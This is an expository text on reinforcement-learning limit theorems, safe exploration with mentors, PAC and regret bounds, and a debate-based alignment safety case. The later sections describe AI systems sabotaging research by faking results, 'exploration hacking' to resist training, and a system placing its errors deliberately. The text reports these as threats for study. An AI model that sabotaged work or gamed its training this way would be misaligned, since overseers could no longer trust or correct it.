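Suppose an agent has pressed a button 50 times without benefit. There is a computable world exactly like the real one except that the 51st press brings the highest possible reward forever. If the agent never presses the button again, it would never press it in that world either, so its reward there would stay below the best attainable. An agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable world must therefore press the button again. The same argument applies to the 52nd press and every later one.

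Suppose that each press has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent. Its chance of surviving is at most about 37 percent for 100 presses and 0.004 percent for 1,000. If it keeps pressing for as long as it survives, it will be destroyed with probability 1.

In general, any event either happens or becomes *inaccessible*, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost all such opportunities "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose the ability to destroy itself without losing many other abilities. The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, whose opportunities may continue if they become rare.

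The proof assumes that the agent must succeed in all computable environments and that the real environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action brings near-maximal rewards forever. The second assumption is needed because an agent already in heaven would have no reason to experiment. Cohen and colleagues add that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything even if a heaven is within reach.

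One of the authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle it by jumping.

The theorem also concerns only the limit. An agent can follow a safe routine for a trillion steps, then start exploring, and still be asymptotically optimal, by the argument about replacing the beginning. So the theorem doesn't imply that a robot that works for ten years will destroy itself. But the agents people have designed start exploring much earlier. Cohen and colleagues tested three of them on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, and these agents explored until they fell in.

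### An agent that never tries

A Bayesian agent can decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It predicts with a mixture like Solomonoff's and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal because it may stop exploring.

An agent can have good reason to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though that step may never come. An agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing. Under the example's prior, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is then less than 1 percent. Trying again would mean giving up a certain reward of 0.5, and the agent values the next step's reward at 0.9 times the present one. It therefore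 never tries again, and won't find out if the action starts to give a reward at step 1,000.

But whether an agent explores at all depends on its prior. For any computable policy, even a bad one, Leike and Hutter constructed a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow it. This prior gives most of its probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent obeys the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it disobeys. Suppose this world gets 99 percent and an ordinary mixture of computable worlds gets the rest. Disobeying then has an expected value of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying.

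As long as the agent follows the required policy, its observations never weaken its belief in the threat, because the threatening world and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions. That policy could be to do nothing, if that brings a little reward, or to predict a sequence of bits and get only one in three right, which is worse than guessing. The threat fails only against an agent that cares about nothing beyond the next reward.

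The coin watcher's bad prior was only a short-run problem, because 79 million tosses were enough to overcome it. But the dogmatic agent can remain wrong forever about what would happen if it acted differently, because it never collects the evidence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to classes of environments that don't contain the agent's own mixture.

Extra exploration is the usual remedy, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends it. One form is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent repeatedly picks a world at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. This makes the agent weakly asymptotically optimal, so the theorem about trying everything applies to it.

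### Ways to deal with traps

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, sort its guarantees by what they assume. Some assume that the agent can recover from every error. Others give it prior knowledge, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy that is known to be safe. A few let it ask for help. The main options differ in whether they promise anything at a finite time:

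| Response | Main assumption | Promise at a finite time |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude traps | The agent can recover from every error | A limit on regret |
| Let a mentor do the exploring | The mentor explores safely | None |
| Be pessimistic and consult a mentor | The agent's models can recognize the harm | A limit on the chance of new kinds of harm, but not on lost reward |
| Delegate doubtful actions to an adviser | The adviser never enters a trap, and the possible worlds are few | A limit on regret for a given planning horizon |
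| Ask for help in unfamiliar situations | What is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones | Limits on regret and added risk for a given number of steps |

The most common response is to exclude traps, by assuming either that every state can be reached from every other or that someone resets the agent after each attempt. This works for a computer game, but Plaut and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. Kosoy adds that if the class of environments is general enough, algorithms with good regret bounds under resets eventually enter every trap they encounter.

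### Letting someone else explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, it hands over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from what the mentor does. The agent starts with a finite amount to learn, so this probability approaches zero. They also prove that Mentee's expected future reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be.

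On the grid with traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 percent of steps and earned more reward than the mentor or any of the three asymptotically optimal agents.

The theorems, however, hold only in the limit, and they again compare Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's actual position. If Mentee has jammed the machine, the mentor couldn't earn anything from there either, so Mentee still counts as matching the mentor. Cohen and colleagues admit that Mentee could still reach a state of destruction while acting on its own beliefs. Replacing asymptotic optimality with the mentor's performance as the benchmark makes exploration safer, but the guarantee still covers only performance in the limit.

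### Pessimism

An agent could also apply the maximin rule and judge each action by its worst possible outcome. *Infra-Bayesianism* develops this idea for uncertainty that the agent can't express as a single probability distribution. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a working agent of this kind had lower worst-case regret than classical learners. The experiment used simple problems in which actions don't change the agent's later situation, so it doesn't establish a regret bound for environments with traps.

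Pessimism alone doesn't help an agent choose between the two levers, because both have the same worst outcome. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) therefore combines pessimism with a mentor. The agent takes its most probable models of the world until they cover a fraction β of its total belief, say 95 percent, and chooses the policy with the best worst case across those models. If every policy has a worst case of 0, it asks the mentor. It would therefore ask before first pulling a lever, and a mentor who knew the machine would choose the safe lever.

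The agent also asks when the mentor seems likely to do much better. As with Mentee, its reward approaches at least the mentor's level and its requests become rare, both only in the limit. But Cohen and Hutter also prove a result that covers every step from the first. For any event that the agent's models can recognize, the probability that the agent will ever be the one to cause it for the first time is at most

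> (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*).

Here *w* is the prior probability of the true world, and *c* measures how *w* compares with the prior probability of an altered world that is identical to the true one until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterward.

The doctored world works like the threat in a dogmatic prior. It predicts as well as the true world until the event happens, so earlier observations can't discredit it. As long as the agent still considers this model, any action that would cause the event has a worst case of 0. This is why Leike and Hutter's agent obeys an arbitrary policy and Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids doing anything unprecedented.

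This guarantee covers the short run, and the designers don't need to list the disasters in advance. However, how pessimistic they must make the agent depends on *w* and *c*, which nobody knows for the real world. If *w* is 0.001 and *c* is 0.01, keeping the probability below 5 percent requires β to be at least 0.9999995. The bound gives no protection once the mentor has caused the event. It also doesn't limit lost reward, and Cohen and Hutter note that traps make regret bounds impossible in fully general environments. Finally, calculating the agent's beliefs is infeasible except for very simple sets of models.

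### Regret bounds with help

Kosoy gets a regret bound by making much stronger assumptions. She assumes that there are finitely many possible worlds, each with finitely many states and actions. She also assumes that in every state, the adviser takes only actions that avoid traps and has at least some fixed chance of taking the best one. The agent picks a possible world according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for that world for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action in the current state in every world the agent still considers possible. If so, the agent treats the action as safe and takes it. Otherwise, it lets the adviser choose.

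In the lever example, the agent needs to delegate only once. The regret bound compares the agent with the best policy followed from the start, so it counts all the loss from falling into a trap. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on its total regret grows by a factor of about 1,000 and the limit on delegations by a factor of about 10. Loss per round therefore shrinks, and delegation becomes very rare.

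This guarantee covers finite times, but it can require a very long planning horizon. Going from ten possible worlds to 1,000 raises the upper bound on regret more than a thousandfold, and the horizon must be about three trillion times longer to bring the bound on loss per round back to its earlier level. The designers must also choose the horizon in advance, because the agent's settings depend on it.

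Plaut and colleagues drop the assumption of finitely many states, since a real agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. Their agent asks for help when its situation differs too much from those in which the mentor has already shown it what to do. They assume that the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn, and that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Under these assumptions, they bound how much more likely the agent is than the mentor to cause a catastrophe over a given number of steps. This extra risk shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, because the agent is more cautious at each step when it has more steps to take.

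They also prove that the average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero as the assignment gets longer. They measure regret from a common starting point, so it includes what an agent loses by falling into a trap.

The extra risk shrinks more slowly when a situation takes more numbers to describe. With one number, halving the upper bound on that risk requires an assignment about 16 times as long. With ten, it requires one about four million times as long, and the upper bound on requests for help, ignoring constants, is still more than half of the first million steps. A surgeon's or driver's situation takes far more than ten numbers to describe, so for such work the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle but guarantees little within a career.

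The regret bounds also require a mentor who already knows which actions are safe. People who teach mushroom picking have this knowledge, but it comes from past experience, including that of people who ate poisonous ones.

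## Counting an agent's errors and policy changes

Many theorems about learning agents need no mentor because they assume that the agent starts afresh after every attempt, so no trap can last beyond one attempt. Researchers can count these agents' errors and policy changes, much as learning theorists count an inquirer's errors and changes of mind.

### Large errors and small ones

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, compare the main ways of counting mistakes. They divide an agent's life into *episodes* of equal length. In each episode the agent follows a *policy*, a rule that picks an action for every situation. The *gap* for an episode is the expected reward of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's policy. There are two common ways to measure failure from a series of gaps:

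- The *error count* for a margin ε is the number of episodes, over the agent's whole unending life, in which the gap is larger than ε.
- *Regret* is the sum of the gaps so far.

Dann and colleagues object that regret doesn't distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. In drug treatment, for example, we would want to tell rare severe complications from frequent minor side effects. Suppose each patient is one episode, and the gap between the best treatment and the worst is 1. Two agents treat 10,000 patients each:

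| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get the best treatment | 9,990 | 0 |
| Gap for each of the others | 1 | 0.001 |
| Regret | 10 | 10 |
| Errors larger than 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Errors larger than 0.0005 | 10 | 10,000 |

If the worst treatment is fatal, most people would prefer Agent B. Agent B also has the lower error count for a margin of 0.5, but Agent A has the lower count for a margin of 0.0005.

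A *PAC* guarantee for agents fixes one margin in advance and gives a limit on the error count that holds with high probability. The name comes from the "probably approximately correct" standard that the botanist used. The guarantee doesn't specify when the errors occur, so Agent A's ten victims could be the first ten patients or the last ten. It also ignores gaps smaller than the margin, so an agent whose gap is always half the margin makes no errors by this count, although it never reaches the best policy. Many algorithms designed for PAC guarantees behave like this because they stop learning once they are within the margin.

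A regret guarantee has the opposite weakness. Regret is *sublinear* if the average gap approaches zero. Like weak asymptotic optimality, a guarantee of sublinear regret allows serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough. An agent that gives the worst treatment to patients 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the best treatment to everyone else, has a regret of only 12 after a trillion patients.

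Both measures are harder to audit than a forecaster's regret, because an agent's gap compares the agent with the best possible policy, which nobody knows unless they already know how the environment works.

### Why low regret requires endless experiments

Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can combine sublinear expected regret with a PAC guarantee for a small margin in every environment. This is true even if the agent only chooses between two treatments with fixed success rates.

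Suppose treatment A cures 60 percent of patients and treatment B cures 50 percent. With a margin of 0.05, every use of B is an error, so a PAC guarantee requires the agent, with high probability, to stop using B after a limited number of patients. Now suppose B cures 70 percent instead. A run of bad luck could make the results from those few patients look the same as if B cured 50 percent, and the agent would again stop using B. If the chance of this is one in a thousand, the agent's expected regret grows by at least 0.0001 per patient forever, because each later patient given A instead of B adds 0.1 to the regret.

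The agent must try both treatments infinitely often to keep its expected regret sublinear. For a similar reason, an asymptotically optimal agent must keep pressing a button that has never done anything useful.

### Every margin at once

Dann and colleagues propose a stronger standard, *uniform-PAC*. It requires that, with high probability, the number of errors larger than ε stays within a limit for every margin ε at once. The limit can grow no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε as ε shrinks. If the limit is 100/ε², for example, the agent makes at most 400 errors larger than 0.5, 10,000 larger than 0.1, and a million larger than 0.01.

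This implies convergence. For any margin, only finitely many errors are larger, so after the last of them the gap stays within the margin.

It also implies a regret bound. The *j*th largest gap is at most 10/√*j*, because otherwise there would be too many errors of that size. The *T* largest gaps therefore add up to at most 20√*T*, so the average gap is at most 0.2 over the first 10,000 episodes and 0.02 over the first million.

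The uniform-PAC standard avoids the impossibility theorem only because it allows a small probability of failure. With that probability, an agent that meets the standard may settle on the worse treatment and never try the better one again.

Dann and colleagues also built an algorithm, UBEV, that meets the standard. Like many learning algorithms, it adds an allowance for uncertainty to its estimate of each action's value, then picks the action with the highest total. In earlier algorithms of this kind, the allowance keeps growing as episodes go by, so the agent eventually tries every action again. UBEV's allowance depends only on how often the agent has tried that action, so the agent can permanently stop choosing a bad one.

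Uniform-PAC rules out most of the absurdly bad starts that convergence permits. An agent limited to 400 errors larger than 0.5 can't give the worst treatment to its first trillion patients. But Uniform-PAC sets no deadline for those errors, so some could come after a trillion good decisions.

### How often the policy changes

A hospital that adopts a new treatment protocol has to retrain its staff, and Kuhn thought a similar burden was one reason scientists are slow to replace a theory. Some researchers therefore limit an agent's *switching cost*, the number of times it changes its policy. This is the closest counterpart to a limit on mind changes. They also require low regret, because an agent that never changes its policy has no switching cost but may never learn anything.

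The number of policy changes depends on what we call a change. If a new protocol alters the treatment of 30 kinds of patient, the *global* switching cost is 1 and the *local* switching cost is 30. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) uses the local count and presents an algorithm whose regret grows roughly with √*T* while its policy changes grow only with log *T*. *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* (2021) uses the global count, because the local count necessarily grows with the number of situations.

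A common way to get logarithmic growth is to update only when the number of observations has doubled. That means about 20 updates in a million observations and 40 in a trillion.

Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, found an algorithm that needs even fewer policy changes, with the number growing as log log *T*. Between a million steps and a trillion, log *T* doubles from 13.8 to 27.6, but log log *T* rises only from 2.6 to 3.3. They also proved that the number of changes must grow at least this fast for any algorithm with regret of about √*T*.

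The raven question never requires more than one change of mind. Log log *T* has no upper limit, but it doesn't reach 10 until *T* has more than 9,500 digits, so the difference doesn't matter in practice.

Adding a regret bound also limits how long an agent can wait. An inquirer who only minimizes mind changes may see a trillion green emeralds without forming an opinion. But an agent with a poor policy adds to its regret in every episode. If its regret must stay below 20√*T* and its initial policy has a gap of 0.5, it has to change that policy within 1,600 episodes.

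A low switching cost does not itself limit harm, because an agent can do a great deal of damage with one bad policy. A limit on errors does not require a low switching cost either. UBEV has such a limit, yet it works out a new policy after every episode.

### How agents differ from inquirers

Learning theorists count every change of mind as one. This may be tolerable for opinions about ravens, but a count of errors should not treat a prescription that kills a patient the same as one that causes a mild headache. Regret weights errors by size, but it requires a common scale, and on any such scale enough small harms equal a large one. If a death adds 1 to regret and a headache adds 0.001, a thousand headaches add as much as a death. Someone who rejects that trade-off needs a separate limit on severe errors.

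An inquirer can also withhold judgement and lose only time, but an agent who waits is still following a policy. A doctor who gives no treatment until more evidence comes in has chosen not to treat the patients who are ill now, and some of them may die as a result.

The ornithologist can look at another raven without giving up her conjecture, but a doctor can't find out whether a rejected treatment is better without giving it to someone. To keep expected regret sublinear whatever the success rates are, the doctor has to switch from the better treatment to the worse one infinitely often. These switches resemble an endless series of regressive mind changes, which an inquirer should avoid.

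### Asymptotic guarantees at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, hopes to use limit theorems as part of the evidence that an advanced AI system is safe. In a 2025 research agenda, it describes an *asymptotic guarantee* as a proof that a system will meet some specification if its training has enough resources, such as time, good human data and network capacity.

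"Enough" leaves the familiar gap, as AISI acknowledges in its agenda. AISI wants to combine the proofs with evidence that training does converge, and it admits that it is far from being able to use such guarantees as the basis for a *safety case*, a developer's evidence-based argument that people can safely use a system in a particular setting.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what such an argument might look like. In debate, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct. They narrow their disagreement until they reach a point that a human can judge, and the winner gets the reward. Debate is meant to make honesty the winning strategy, even on questions too hard for the judge to answer alone.

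The system in the sketch does AI research inside a company. It works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The main danger considered is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The argument that it won't cause an unacceptable outcome has four main claims:

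1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. While the system is in use, this fraction stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first two claims, like a convergence theorem, concern what happens if training goes on long enough. The other two are needed to get from that long-run result to safety at a particular time.

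### Reaching an honest equilibrium

Developers can see whether a system's rewards have stopped improving, but this doesn't show that it has found the best strategy. A debater might engage in *exploration hacking*, deliberately avoiding a strategy, such as pointing out a certain kind of flaw, so that training never rewards it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) reports evidence that language models can learn to resist training this way.

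Buhl and colleagues therefore require an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards, but they concede that nobody yet knows how to get one. It may be very hard in general, because if a system has learned something that random trial would almost never uncover, its developers can't easily tell that it is passing up rewards.

The second claim has a different difficulty. Developers use debate because they can't check the system's answers directly, so they compare the answers with an imaginary debate that follows every argument and counterargument to the end, with a human judge for each. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the sketch, divides the problem into whether every slightly altered version of this enormous computation would be safe and whether training for debate produces one of those versions. If human judges are systematically biased, the answer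 to the first question may be no, in which case perfect convergence would only reproduce their bias.

### Why training has to continue

Even a system that has reached an honest equilibrium may meet new kinds of questions once people use it, or behave well only during training. In the sketch, training therefore never ends. The developers use debates to evaluate every answer and action, and they retrain the system after every *k* steps.

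To limit the cost of errors between updates, Buhl and colleagues use a regret bound. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than ρ*k*√*T*. If training leaves an error rate of ε′, they suggest the bound

> ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*,

up to a constant factor. Suppose ρ is 1, the system retrains every 10 steps, and it is wrong one time in a thousand. Leaving out the constant, the two terms are:

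| Decisions | Loss while learning | Loss from remaining errors | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.101 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.002 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.0011 |

The system's loss per decision approaches 0.001, while a convergent method's would approach zero. The developers therefore need a setting that tolerates the remaining errors.

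### A setting that tolerates errors

Buhl and colleagues call a setting *low-stakes* if a few decisions can do only a little damage. They assume the worst about each remaining error, and argue that successful sabotage would require at least *Z* bad actions in a single run. Developers must then show that the system is very unlikely to take that many.

An average error rate isn't enough to show this. Suppose that *Z* is 20, each run has 5,000 actions, and one action in a thousand is bad, or five per run on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one run is about one in three million. But a system could behave perfectly in three runs out of four and take 20 bad actions in the fourth. It would have the same average error rate but reach 20 bad actions in a quarter of its runs. Learning theorists usually treat the remaining failures as random, but AISI's agenda warns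 that in the worst case an advanced system could choose where they occur.

The last two claims fail in high-stakes settings, where one or a few errors can cause a disaster before retraining can help. Buhl and colleagues have some early ideas for such settings, including debating candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. They conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

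### Later work on debate

The most direct progress has been on the second claim. The debate protocol behind the sketch guaranteed correct answers only on average over a range of questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for the same class of problems that works for each question separately and makes honesty a debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does.

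In one example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose a debater says that 66 of 99 papers support the claim, when at most 49 do. At least 17 of the 66 are then false examples, so an opponent who picks one at random has a better than one in four chance of exposing the lie. If the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false example may decide whether the claim is true, and it would be hard to find. The protocol therefore lets the opponent object that the argument depends too much on small errors, and the debater loses.

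With five levels of sub-claims and a one in four chance at each, the opponent catches a lie about once in 1,024 debates, so about 4,700 debates give a 99 percent chance of catching it. Checking every branch would take about 9.5 billion judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it consults human judgement only through questions and answers. The guarantee holds for a finite number of debates, but it concerns the rules of the game and doesn't establish whether training produces debaters who play it well.

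Counting wrong answers also misses some harm. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often choose among several correct arguments and use that choice to influence what the judge learns about other matters. The verdict is still correct, so this influence adds nothing to the error count.

Three of the sketch's four authors have since raised doubts about using AI systems for safety research at all. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that such research will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, even if the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. Other sciences correct their mistakes by trial and error, but if researchers wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe, people could release it before anyone finds the mistake.

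Errors may also be correlated. If ten studies each have a one in ten chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion if they are independent, but one in ten if they share a hidden flaw. Bowkis and colleagues think debate may fail here because it has no good method for combining correlated evidence. This weakens one of the sketch's safeguards, which is to use a paper only if it passes several separate debates, because judges who miss a flaw in one debate may miss it in all of them.

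The claim that the setting is low-stakes is also doubtful, because resetting the data centre doesn't undo what people have already done in response to a false paper.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases from the viewpoint of safety engineering. Engineers in established industries use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers tend to use one to justify a finished system at release. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, because training continues during use, but most of the sketch still concerns one threat, sabotaged research.

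Members of AISI's alignment team have also helped found Resolution, a nonprofit research organization, to continue this kind of work. Its founders write that asymptotic guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, where they don't aim to prove any. They hope instead to prove guarantees that depend on assumptions about training, and then to bring practice as close to those assumptions as possible. They add that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them.

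### Questions to ask about a limit theorem

The dispute over Reichenbach's argument suggests six questions to ask about any theorem that promises good behaviour in the limit. The answers for uniform-PAC agents and for the debate sketch are:

| Question | Uniform-PAC agent | Debate safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Which worlds does the guarantee cover? | Those with finitely many situations and actions, and a fresh start for every episode | Those where training reaches equilibrium and the judges have little systematic bias |
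| What does it compare the agent with? | The best policy for each episode | A debate that follows every argument to the end |
| Is there a deadline? | No | Not for reaching equilibrium, but retraining follows every *k* steps |
| How many errors does it allow? | A limited number for each margin | A fraction ε of all actions |
| How bad can an error be? | As bad as one episode permits | As bad as the setting permits |
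| Can errors be undone? | Yes, by assumption | Only if nobody has acted on them |

Good answers to some of the questions can't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, the agent with two levers makes at most one error, but that error jams the machine permanently.
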